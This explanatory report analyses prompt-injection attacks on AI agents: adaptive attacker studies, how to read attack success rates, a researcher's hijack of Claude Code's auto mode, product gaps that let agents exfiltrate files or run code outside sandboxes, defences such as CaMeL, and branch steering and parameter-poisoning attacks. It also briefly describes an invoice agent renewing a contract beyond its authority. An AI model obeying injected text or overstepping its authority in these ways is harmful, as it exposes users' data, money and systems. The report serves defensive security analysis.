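The laboratories have made clear progress since the competition. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's arena now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether the models had become immune or the attacks too weak.

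In November 2026 they published a test with 100 scenarios and a new attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that shared what they learned and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The attacker always tried to get the model to take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health reading while the user was booking a tutor. Because the action was harmless, the model couldn't pass just by recognising danger, so the test showed whether it would obey a stranger at all. Google's safeguards outside the model were turned off.

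The next table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once. The columns differ in the model that powered the attacking agents and in the number of attempts.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
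| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

In the main test, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from three weaker versions of the attacker. If the researchers had tested only those versions, they could have reported that no attack succeeded. A stronger attacker succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios with the same number of attempts, and in 34 with more attempts. A result of zero therefore needs to be reported with a description of the attacker, and it may become outdated when a more capable model comes on the market, even if the product hasn't changed.

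These figures don't measure the risk of using Gemini as a finished product, because a model might well refuse harmful actions more often than harmless ones, and the safeguards would stop some attacks. In a separate experiment, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's safeguards on for the older Gemini 3.6 Flash and used a weaker attacker. That attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, while an existing public attack program succeeded in 2. The study included no Claude or GPT models, so it doesn't show how they would compare.

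OpenAI reached a similar conclusion with its automated attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that it found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also found more working attacks than humans did in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is its most resistant model, but the paper describes robustness as "far from solved".

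This result also weakens the claim by the competition's organisers, Dziemian and colleagues, that their rates are an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. They reasoned that participants knew more than real attackers usually do. But a stronger attacker found further weaknesses in the same scenarios, so the human results can't have been the limit.

Even a capable attacker can miss a weakness by sticking to techniques that already work. Damianakis and Psounis point out that an attack success rate measures how often a model fails, not how many different ways it can be made to fail. They cite a Google test in which an attacker restricted to one family of techniques found weaknesses that a general adaptive attacker had missed. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but the restricted one in only 36%.

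### The report against auto mode

Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode became public less than three weeks after Anthropic announced the new default. According to Willison, Rehberger reported that the attack worked about 80% of the time. Willison doesn't say how many trials there were, so the 80% is only a rough guide.

The report is consistent with Trajectory Labs' earlier result of zero, because the attacks in that test were not revised to get past auto mode. The test was held out, which guards against a vendor training on the test attacks but doesn't show what happens when someone studies the product and looks for a way past its defenses.

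Three days after relaying the report, Willison agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The harm came from the agent's working environment.

The distinction is correct, and it matters when counting how often models obey injected text, a count that is still zero. But a company that turns on auto mode wants to know whether an outsider can run harmful code on its computers, and this happened in Rehberger's trials. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. A buyer who asks a vendor only about "prompt injection" may get a truthful answer that leaves out such cases.

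### When the vendors' reply holds

Vendors reply, as Anthropic did about its own tests, that adaptive testers get more attempts and better access than real attackers usually have. Independent researchers largely agree on the facts. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, say their results favour the attacker and don't estimate the risk in real use.

The reply is strongest for an agent that a company built for its own use. Suppose it reads invoices from a short list of suppliers, uses tools that nobody outside has seen and sends its results only to staff. An attacker can't buy a copy to practise on and would have to guess what the agent can do. The attacker would learn nothing from most failed attempts, and each one would leave a suspicious message in the company's records. High attack success rates from a test that gives attackers full access probably overstate the danger here, provided somebody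 checks those records.

It is much weaker for products that anyone can buy, because an attacker can make the early mistakes on a private copy, where the eventual victim won't see them. The vendor might notice, since the practice runs on its service. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the attacker can practise without that risk. Ma and colleagues needed only six rounds of revision. CAISI's attacks worked in settings their writers hadn't practised on, so the copy doesn't have to match the victim's setup exactly.

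Attackers can also learn from some agents which attempts worked. A customer-service agent replies to strangers by design, and each reply shows how it handled the last message. An attacker who tries to redirect a payment only has to check whether the money arrived.

Updates help vendors because an attack refined against one version of a model may fail against the next, forcing the attacker to start again. The old Gray Swan attacks, for example, now mostly fail against recent Gemini models. Customers benefit when their vendor keeps testing and retraining, but a company that runs a downloaded model and leaves it unchanged for a year gets little of this protection.

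The rates from adaptive tests are more relevant for the mail assistant, because anyone can subscribe to it and practise attacks. Users can expect many ordinary spammers to fail, since most won't bother to practise. But users can learn very little from a fixed-test score about how well the assistant would resist an attacker who has practised.

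## What a low success rate means for an organisation

A company that lets an agent read its mail wants to know how many attacks are likely to work in a year, but vendors publish percentages instead. Before using a percentage, a buyer has to find out what it measures, because a single test can produce one figure below 1% and another above 30%.

### Attempts and scenarios

In the coding test that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the automated attacker Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Of those 8,000 attempts, 0.56% succeeded, or about 45. Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%.

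The rate per attempt estimates how often one hostile message works, averaged over many kinds of task. The rate per scenario is the share of those tasks that an attacker can break with 200 tries. The first rate is more relevant to an agent that rarely meets a hostile message, and the second to an agent that faces a persistent attacker.

With Anthropic's probes on, Shade succeeded in 0.18% of attempts (about 14) and in 4 of the 40 scenarios. Both rates were about two-thirds lower than without the probes. But in the scenarios that Shade still broke, it succeeded about as often as before, an average of between three and four times in 200 attempts. The counts are small, but the probes seem to have protected some tasks completely and others hardly at all, so the benefit to a customer depends on which tasks its agent does.

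The number of broken scenarios also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If Shade had made ten attempts at each scenario instead of 200, it would have made 400 attempts, and about two of them (0.56%) would have succeeded on average. No more than about two scenarios, on average, would then have counted as broken, with the same model and attacker. Anthropic's browser test and the Trajectory Labs test both allowed ten attempts per scenario, so a buyer can't compare their scenario counts with the 13 of 40.

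A low average success rate can conceal a much higher rate on one task. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%). All of those successes were in one scenario, which had 200 attempts, so the success rate there was 7.5%. A company whose agent does a similar task should plan for the 7.5% rate.

These figures can also change while the model stays the same. The Fable 5.1 system card, which Anthropic published in September, included new coding results for Opus 5, again with Shade making 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. This time 2.68% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 27 scenarios. With probes, 0.39% succeeded, with at least one success in 11 scenarios. The tests now included requests that Anthropic's misuse safeguards pass to the older Opus 4.8, which may explain much of the increase. A buyer who relied on the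 July card would have used a per-attempt rate almost five times too low for the setup tested in September.

### When the attacker tries again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

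For p = 0.2% and k = 15, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.998^15, or about 0.970. That leaves a 3.0% chance of at least one success.

Gray Swan's benchmark can be used to check the formula. For the July version, Gray Swan chose 1,130 attacks from its competitions that had worked on several models. The attacks cover 28 scenarios, and Anthropic reported the chance of success after one attempt and after 15. The table also includes an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark are in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

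| Model | Success rate at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and for Opus 4.5 the gap widens with more attempts. This happens because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Imagine ten scenarios. In one, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and in the other nine, no attempt can succeed. The average success rate is 3%, so the formula predicts 37% after 15 attempts. The actual result is about 10%, because the attacker almost certainly breaks the one weak scenario and never breaks the other nine. Across all ten scenarios, attempts aren't independent, because attempts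 at the same scenario share its difficulty. After 14 failures, an attacker is probably facing one of the hard scenarios, so the 15th attempt is less likely than average to succeed.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in data on jailbreaks. For each of 159 harmful prompts, the success rate over repeated attempts followed the formula. The average success rate across all the prompts usually rose much more slowly, because a small group of very resistant prompts held it down. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its average rose faster because attackers could break it on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts.

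A better forecast needs the spread of difficulty as well as the average. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate that spread from a small test and then scale up the result:

share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α is small when many cases are very hard to break. In their tests, which were also on jailbreaks, 100 attempts per prompt were enough to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points.

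In the results for Opus 4.5, 66.4% of cases were unbroken after 10 attempts and 37% after 100, so ten times as many attempts multiplied the unbroken share by 0.56. If that pattern continued, about 21% would be unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and the attacker would have succeeded in 79%. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but they show that the success rate can keep rising long after the first few attempts.

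Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The ranking of two products could reverse in the same way, so comparing them on a single attempt may mislead a buyer who expects persistent attackers.

For a benchmark average, the simple formula gives an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, provided the attacker doesn't improve between attempts. An adaptive attacker does improve and can exceed that limit. The limit also doesn't apply to a single organisation, whose agent may do only one or two kinds of task. In the weak computer-use scenario, for example, 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so 15 independent attempts would give an attacker a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

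By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 had risen to 0.4% with one attempt and 4.8% with 15. Fable 5.1 did better, at 0.1% and 1.0%. But in the September coding test, where substitute models answered many of its requests, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5. Attacks on it succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios. The better choice therefore depends on which test is closer to the buyer's intended work.

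### What zero successes prove

Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode, and none succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not turn up in 720 attempts. To find how high the rate could plausibly be, a buyer can look for the rate at which 720 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

1. All 720 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^720.
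2. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/720), which is about 0.9958.
3. So p is about 0.42%.

This is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation, and 3 ÷ 720 is also 0.42%.

The calculation treats the 720 attempts as independent, but they were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test provides only 72 independent results. The bound is then about 4% (3 ÷ 72), and it applies to the share of scenarios an attacker could break.

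Running each scenario ten times helps find those where attacks often succeed, but it can easily miss those where they rarely do. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again, but many failed. If an attack works half the time, ten runs would miss it only once in about 1,000 tests, because 0.5^10 is roughly 0.001. If it works once in 100 attempts, ten runs would miss it 90% of the time. For a company deciding whether its own task is safe, 4% is the more prudent bound, because its task is effectively one more scenario.

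Both bounds also hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. No calculation can extend the result to attackers who revise their attacks to beat auto mode.

The test is also weak evidence of how much auto mode adds, because Anthropic reports that attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks bypassed. Even if auto mode had no effect, a model with that attack success rate would have about a 52% chance of resisting 720 attempts in a row (0.9991^720 ≈ 0.52). Three such models would all do so about 14% of the time.

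The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's browser test, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. The upper bound is 3 ÷ 129, or 2.3% of scenarios like those in the test. This is a very good result, but it is consistent with one task in 50 being breakable.

### From a rate to a year's exposure

A company can estimate the number of successful attacks in a year by multiplying the number of untrusted items its agents read that year by the share that are hostile and the share of hostile items that succeed. The figures below are illustrative.

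- A company has 1,000 employees whose agents each read 20 outside messages a day. Over 250 working days, that makes 5 million items.
- One item in 10,000 is hostile, which makes 500.
- Each hostile item succeeds 0.2% of the time, and 500 × 0.002 = 1.

The company should expect an average of one successful attack a year. Some years would have none and others several. The chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.998^500, or 63%.

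The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Hostile items a year | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1 | 63% |
| Success rate of 0.02% | 500 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Success rate of 0.42%, the upper bound from 0 of 720 | 500 | 2.1 | 88% |
| Success rate of 2% | 500 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| One item in 1,000 is hostile | 5,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| One item in 1,000,000 is hostile | 5 | 0.01 | 1% |
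| 50,000 items a year | 5 | 0.01 | 1% |

The share of items that are hostile matters as much as the success rate, but a company usually knows it far less precisely. If the company's guess is off by a factor of ten, its estimate of successful attacks will be too, however carefully the vendor measured the success rate. The volume of items is easier to count, and the company can partly control it.

The 0.2% matches the July result for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark at one attempt. It is probably too high for ordinary spam, because Gray Swan selected attacks that had already worked on several models and Claude ran without its probes. It may be too low for attacks by someone who has studied the company's agent. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their competition's rates as the risk in real use, but add that even low rates matter when agents process thousands of outside items a day.

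The 63% figure assumes that hostile items succeed or fail independently, but in practice many will be copies of one another, sent to identical agents. Suppose the 500 hostile items are five different messages, each sent to 100 employees, and that a message works either on every copy of the agent or on none. The expected number of successes is still one a year, but the chance of any success falls to 1 − 0.998^5, or 1%, and a message that works hits 100 employees at once. Real attacks probably fall somewhere between these two cases. A company that could survive one hijacked mailbox but not a hundred should worry more about the case where messages are copied.

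A company can also start with the risk it will accept and calculate the success rate it needs. If it wants no more than a 1% chance of a successful attack in a year with 500 independent hostile items, each item may succeed only about 0.002% of the time, or once in 50,000. To support that rate with a test in which nothing succeeds, the tester would need about 3 ÷ 0.00002, or 150,000, independent attempts, compared with the 720 per model that Trajectory Labs made.

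Few buyers could pay for a test that large. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a possible alternative in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted response, then use the highest of those probabilities to forecast unwanted responses over many more queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But the behaviours they studied included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, so the method would need separate testing on prompt injection.

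### Counting the critics' successes

High success rates need as much scrutiny as low ones. The Decoder reports a 63% success rate against Opus 4.5 for an attacker who gets 100 attempts at what the article calls "very strong" attacks. In the Gray Swan competition, 0.5% of all attempts against the same model succeeded, including clumsy ones in the count. When the organisers reran attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5. All three figures are accurate, and they differ largely because the testers counted different attacks and allowed different numbers of tries.

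Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's auto mode is the best-known counterexample to Anthropic's figure of zero. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports success rates of 60% to 80% across three variants, each of which Rehberger ran five times. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four, for a total of ten successes in 15 runs.

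Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If three of the five succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 95%. If four succeed, it is about 28% to over 99%. The difference between a rate of 60% and a headline figure of "up to 80%" is one successful run. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack, "but not comprehensive".

The successes were too frequent to be a fluke. If the attack really worked only once in 100 tries, three or more successes in five runs would happen about once in 100,000 such tests. Even one success would have disproved a claim that auto mode stops every attack, but Anthropic claimed much less in its reply to Rehberger. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee".

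A product can withstand the attacks in all 72 of Trajectory Labs' scenarios and still fail most of the time in another scenario. But a company can't use 80% as the success rate for every hostile item in the exposure calculation. That figure would apply only to items as well prepared as Rehberger's, and the company can't tell from 15 runs how many of those it will receive.

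## Whether limits outside the model contain the damage

A company that can't predict how many attacks will succeed can still limit the damage each one does. In May 2026 Anthropic described two ways it does this with its own agents. It supervises them by having a person or a classifier such as auto mode approve their actions, and it contains them by restricting in advance which files, networks and accounts they can reach. Anthropic says it has put most of its engineering effort into containment, and that many of its most surprising security failures happened there too.

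Containment relies on ordinary software to enforce limits, so the wording of an attack makes no difference. If the assistant's login lacks permission to delete mail, a stranger's message can still cause the model to request a deletion, but the mail server rejects the request. Willison therefore prefers to assume that an agent might do anything its permissions allow, and to rely on limits outside the agent.

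OpenAI's guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), suggests comparing agents by their "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. For a mail assistant that can send and delete, this could be the theft of every private message and the loss of the whole inbox. If a person has to approve each outgoing email, the assistant can still empty the inbox. OpenAI also warns that approving what an agent sends doesn't prevent it from disclosing data through some other permitted route.

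### Taking permissions away

The Rule of Two lets an unsupervised agent have at most two of three risky properties. Meta describes three ways to apply it to an imaginary mail assistant called Email-Bot. The bot could read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so that a stranger's message never reaches the model. It could run without access to private data or sensitive systems, such as in a test environment. Or it could read everything but send new mail only to trusted recipients, unless a person has checked the draft.

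If a mail assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, it misses those from new customers, and taking away its access to private data removes the reason for having it. Most users would probably choose to restrict sending instead. Willison makes the same choice for agents in general, calling the outgoing route by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful.

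The rule applies to a single session, in which the model keeps working from the same sequence of text. Meta says an agent can sometimes change its permissions during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any hostile text from the web remains in the sequence.

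Software can also limit an agent to the tools its current task requires, which security specialists call least privilege. An agent asked to summarise an inbox needs permission to read mail but not to send or delete it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) measured the effect of this restriction in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that CAISI used. It combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals, and its tools are small programs that change a simulated world, so a script can check afterwards what the agent did.

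In one experiment, researchers used seL4, the core of an operating system, to control which tools an agent based on GPT-4o-mini could call during the AgentDojo benchmark's banking and Slack tasks. Across three runs, attacks succeeded in 46% to 49% of cases when the agent could call every tool, and in 6% to 7% when seL4 restricted it. The model was given the same list of tools with and without the restrictions, so the whole drop came from the calls that seL4 refused.

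The attacks that still succeeded presumably used tools that the task needed. An agent that pays bills must be able to make payments, so least privilege can't remove that ability, even though an attacker could use it too.

### Sandboxes and network rules

According to Willison (2026), Anthropic runs each of its products in a different kind of sandbox. Claude Code uses sandboxing tools for macOS and Linux, while Claude Cowork runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Anthropic reasons that if passwords never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it, whatever the model does.

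A network allowlist is a list of the internet addresses that a program may contact. The software blocks requests to any other address, including requests to load an image.

The table shows how these limits would affect the hostile eighth message in the mail assistant's inbox.

| Limit | What the message can no longer do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only known senders | Reach the model | An attacker writes from a contact's hijacked account |
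| Sending only to approved recipients | Have private mail forwarded to the attacker | The assistant sends something false to a colleague |
| No permission to delete | Empty the inbox | The assistant forwards private mail, if it can send |
| Sandbox | Get at other files on the user's computer | The assistant misuses the mailbox, which it reaches through its own connection |
| Network allowlist | Have data sent to the attacker's website | The assistant sends the data by email, because the mail service is on the list |

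No single limit protects the user from everything, but the limits can be combined. An assistant that can send only to approved recipients, can't delete and can contact only the mail service would leave an attacker with few ways to do lasting harm.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI sells a ready-made combination of such limits, called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business and institutional customers, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. If an injection causes ChatGPT to try to open a web address containing a user's secret, the request never reaches the attacker.

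The setting also turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research and file downloads, and may prevent ChatGPT from displaying images. On personal accounts, it blocks live connections to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. That should stop ChatGPT from using a connected mail account to forward private messages to a stranger.

Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits are deterministic and don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He also inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI labels some network features "Elevated Risk" and says the industry hasn't yet fully addressed the risks they introduce.

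OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page describes the setting's limits. ChatGPT can still read an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file and give a wrong answer because of it. Users can switch the protection off for a single chat. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a company's programmers may be exposed even if its office staff are protected. OpenAI also says it can't guarantee that no data will leak.

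In workspaces that an administrator manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app. The administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI recommends against allowing write actions unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Two companies can therefore both say they use Lockdown Mode while giving their mail assistants quite different permissions.

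### When the rule is looser than its purpose

Software enforces a limit exactly as written, even when that differs from what the person who wrote it meant. Four products had gaps of this kind in 2026.

**Claude Cowork** could contact only a short list of internet domains, including one that belonged to Anthropic. In January, PromptArmor showed that a malicious file could lead Claude to upload the user's files to an attacker's account with Anthropic's own file service. The check let the upload through because the service's address was on the list. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic then added a component that accepts only the Cowork session's own login token. InfoQ concludes that allowing a domain gives access to every function reachable through it.

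**Claude's link rule** was meant to stop the chatbot from putting private data into a web address. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned or, as Willison (2026) explains, that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a test site whose links let Claude pass on personal details through its choice of pages. By July, Anthropic had closed this gap by stopping Claude from following links on fetched pages.

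Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. Willison reported in May that these messages could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened a message, loading the images could give an attacker links to the user's files. A rule that allows only trusted recipients therefore also has to cover what the recipient's software does with the message.

Snowflake's coding agent, Cortex Code, had a list of commands it could run without approval. Hostile text in a code repository led it to run a command that the software wrongly classed as safe. According to Snowflake's CVE-2026-6442 notice, this let an attacker run code on the user's computer, outside the sandbox and without the user's consent. Snowflake fixed the flaw in version 1.0.25, which installs automatically when the program restarts. The notice describes exploitation as "non-deterministic and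 model-dependent", so the attack didn't work every time, but the safety check failed whenever the model requested the command.

Vendors could fix all of these by changing ordinary code. Once Anthropic had stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages, attackers couldn't reopen that route by rewording the attack, an assurance that retraining a model doesn't give. But each fix closes only a route that somebody has found, and nobody has a complete list of the others.

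Some rules are also much easier to get right than others. A rule like "This program has no internet access" is short enough to check. Whoever writes a list of safe commands has to foresee every way someone could use each command, and Willison says he doesn't trust such lists at all. He would rather put the whole agent in a sandbox and accept that it may run anything inside.

### Planning before reading

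The limits described so far give an agent the same permissions for every request, so an assistant that sometimes has to send mail can still send it while reading hostile messages. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that instead works out what the agent may do for each request before the agent reads anything untrusted. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the work between two models.

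Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send the summary to Priya, a colleague.

1. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised, finds Priya's address in the user's contacts and sends the summary there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
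3. The interpreter passes the messages to a second model, which can read them but has no tools. This quarantined model returns a summary, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planner.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The summary came from untrusted mail, and Priya's address came from the contacts.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. For example, the policy might allow mail to an address from the contacts but refuse one that appeared in an incoming message.

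The eighth message reaches only the quarantined model. It can spoil the summary, but it can't make the agent delete anything or send a second email, because the program contains no line that does either.

CaMeL guarantees what security researchers call control flow integrity. Only the planner, which processes no untrusted text, determines which tool calls can happen, in what order and under what conditions. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well either model resists injection. Even if every hostile message succeeded against the quarantined model, that model could not request a new action.

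The guarantee depends on the request containing no text from an attacker. If a user copies text from an attacker's website into the request, the planner reads it. The interpreter and the tools must also work as described, and someone has to write policies that suit the company's work. A policy that allows mail to any address would let the assistant send a file to an address an attacker supplied.

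When agents store results from earlier requests, hostile text saved during one request may also influence a later one. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach to such agents. Its software labels stored results by how secret and how trustworthy they are, and carries those labels over to later requests without showing the planner the contents of the results.

Some jobs don't suit this approach. If a user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list that arrived by email, the planner can't write the program without reading the list. Ordinary filters also did worst on open-ended requests like this one.

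### The same design on a computer screen

CaMeL works most easily with tools whose purpose is clear from their name, such as one that sends an email to a given address. Many agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and they normally check the screen after every step. CaMeL's planner can't do this because the screen may show untrusted content, which the planner must not see.

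In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) propose a solution in which the planner writes instructions in advance for whatever the agent may find. For example, a plan might tell the agent to close a cookie notice if one is visible and otherwise continue. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports what is there, and the interpreter chooses the matching branch. These plans are long, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

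The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a set of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. With a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the unprotected agent completed 24.4% of tasks, and the protected agent completed 29.0% when given three attempts at each. The 29.0% includes 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as completed by default. Without those tasks, the protected agent completed 15.0% on its first attempt.

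Foerster and colleagues also report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of larger models. That figure comes from 109 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen and the best of five attempts counted for each task. This assumes that a person or program can tell which attempt worked. The first attempt succeeded on 28% of tasks. These models are no longer current, and the researchers expect the results to improve with better planners, but so far the protection greatly reduces performance on this kind of work and uses nearly twice as many tokens per run as the unprotected agent.

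The plan also leaves attackers more room here than it does with email. Foerster and colleagues describe an attack they call branch steering, in which misleading content on the screen causes the quarantined model to misread it, so the interpreter takes a branch that suits the attacker. In one test, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice led the agent to click through to a website the attacker controlled. The planner had included a click to close cookie notices because that is a normal part of browsing.

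A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it's hard to write one for clicks, because the same click may close a window or buy a car. The researchers tried two other checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026) also found that a trusted plan isn't enough, and proposed adding limits on individual branches, web requests and tool connections.

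Even so, the design prevents the worst kind of hijacking. A deceptive advertisement can misdirect a click that the plan contains, but it can't make the agent open the user's mail and send the passwords to someone if no branch of the plan includes those steps.

### Permitted actions with the wrong details

An attacker can sometimes succeed by changing only the details of an action the user requested. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the caterer's bill, and a hostile message supplies the attacker's account number in place of the caterer's. The assistant uses the right tool and pays the right amount, but to the wrong account. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, where a parameter is a detail of a tool call, such as the recipient or the amount.

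They added 144 cases to AgentDojo and ran each one twice, once with the attacker's information and once without. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out a tool call containing the detail the attacker wanted. The table gives the results for agents built on Qwen3.6-27B.

| Protection | Attack success rate, per case | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
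| None | 93.1% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| MELON | 79.2% | 86.8% | 2.8% |
| Spotlighting | 69.4% | 92.4% | 25.7% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 86.1% | 44.4% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% | 27.1% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.7% | 43.8% | 29.2% |

Protections that look for strange instructions or unexpected actions did poorly, since the attacks involved neither. DRIFT, which checks each tool call against a plan, did better but still let two in five attacks succeed.

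CaMeL stopped all but one of the 144 attacks. This is probably due to its policies, because a fixed plan alone doesn't control which account number goes into a payment. But the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks with CaMeL as without it. With GPT-4o, the completion rate fell by a similar proportion, from 81.9% to 39.6%. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that require the agent to take details from what it reads, so the drop may be smaller on other tasks.

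AuthorityFlow, the researchers' own method, uses the user's request to decide which sources may supply each detail of an action, then traces each detail to its source before the agent acts. The agent kept most of its usefulness, but the method relies on a language model for its judgements. When the researchers replaced that model with Llama-3.3-70B, the attack success rate rose from 9.0% to 24.3%. A company that chose AuthorityFlow over CaMeL would get more work done but give up part of CaMeL's guarantee.

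The last column of the table also shows that blocking an attack can leave the user's task unfinished. Blocking a payment to a thief, for example, doesn't get the caterer paid. When Wang and colleagues added a step that tried to replace the suspicious detail with a correct one, AuthorityFlow's completion rate under attack rose from 27.1% to 58.3%.

A simpler check can protect against some of these attacks without a planner. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) notes that tools usually return names and addresses in labelled fields, whereas injected text normally arrives in the body of a message. The software it describes allows an action if the user named the destination or a trusted tool returned that destination in a labelled field. Fixed rules cover some exceptions, and a language model may approve some actions the rules refuse. In tests with three models in all four AgentDojo settings,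 no action went to the attacker's chosen destination under the standard attack.

This result assumes that attackers can write only in free text. The assumption is weaker in a mailbox, because anyone who sends a message also supplies the sender's address. Lim and colleagues state that no check on destinations can stop an agent from sending an attacker's text to a legitimate recipient, or from repeating it in an answer.

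An agent can also exceed its authority while staying within each of its permissions. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices an expiring software subscription and renews it. The agent is allowed to pay that supplier, and the amount is below its limit, but nobody gave it authority to sign a new contract. An attacker could exploit the same gap by persuading the agent that the renewal was part of its job.

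### False answers

The eighth message can make a summary false even if the assistant has no permission to change anything. CaMeL would deliver that summary because the user asked for one. Meta likewise says that its Rule of Two doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's response.

The danger grows if a second agent receives the summary and acts on it, because no person is there to notice the mistake and the first agent's lack of write permissions offers no protection. A company therefore has to set limits for the whole chain of agents and treat the first agent's output as untrusted content.

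### The cost in usefulness

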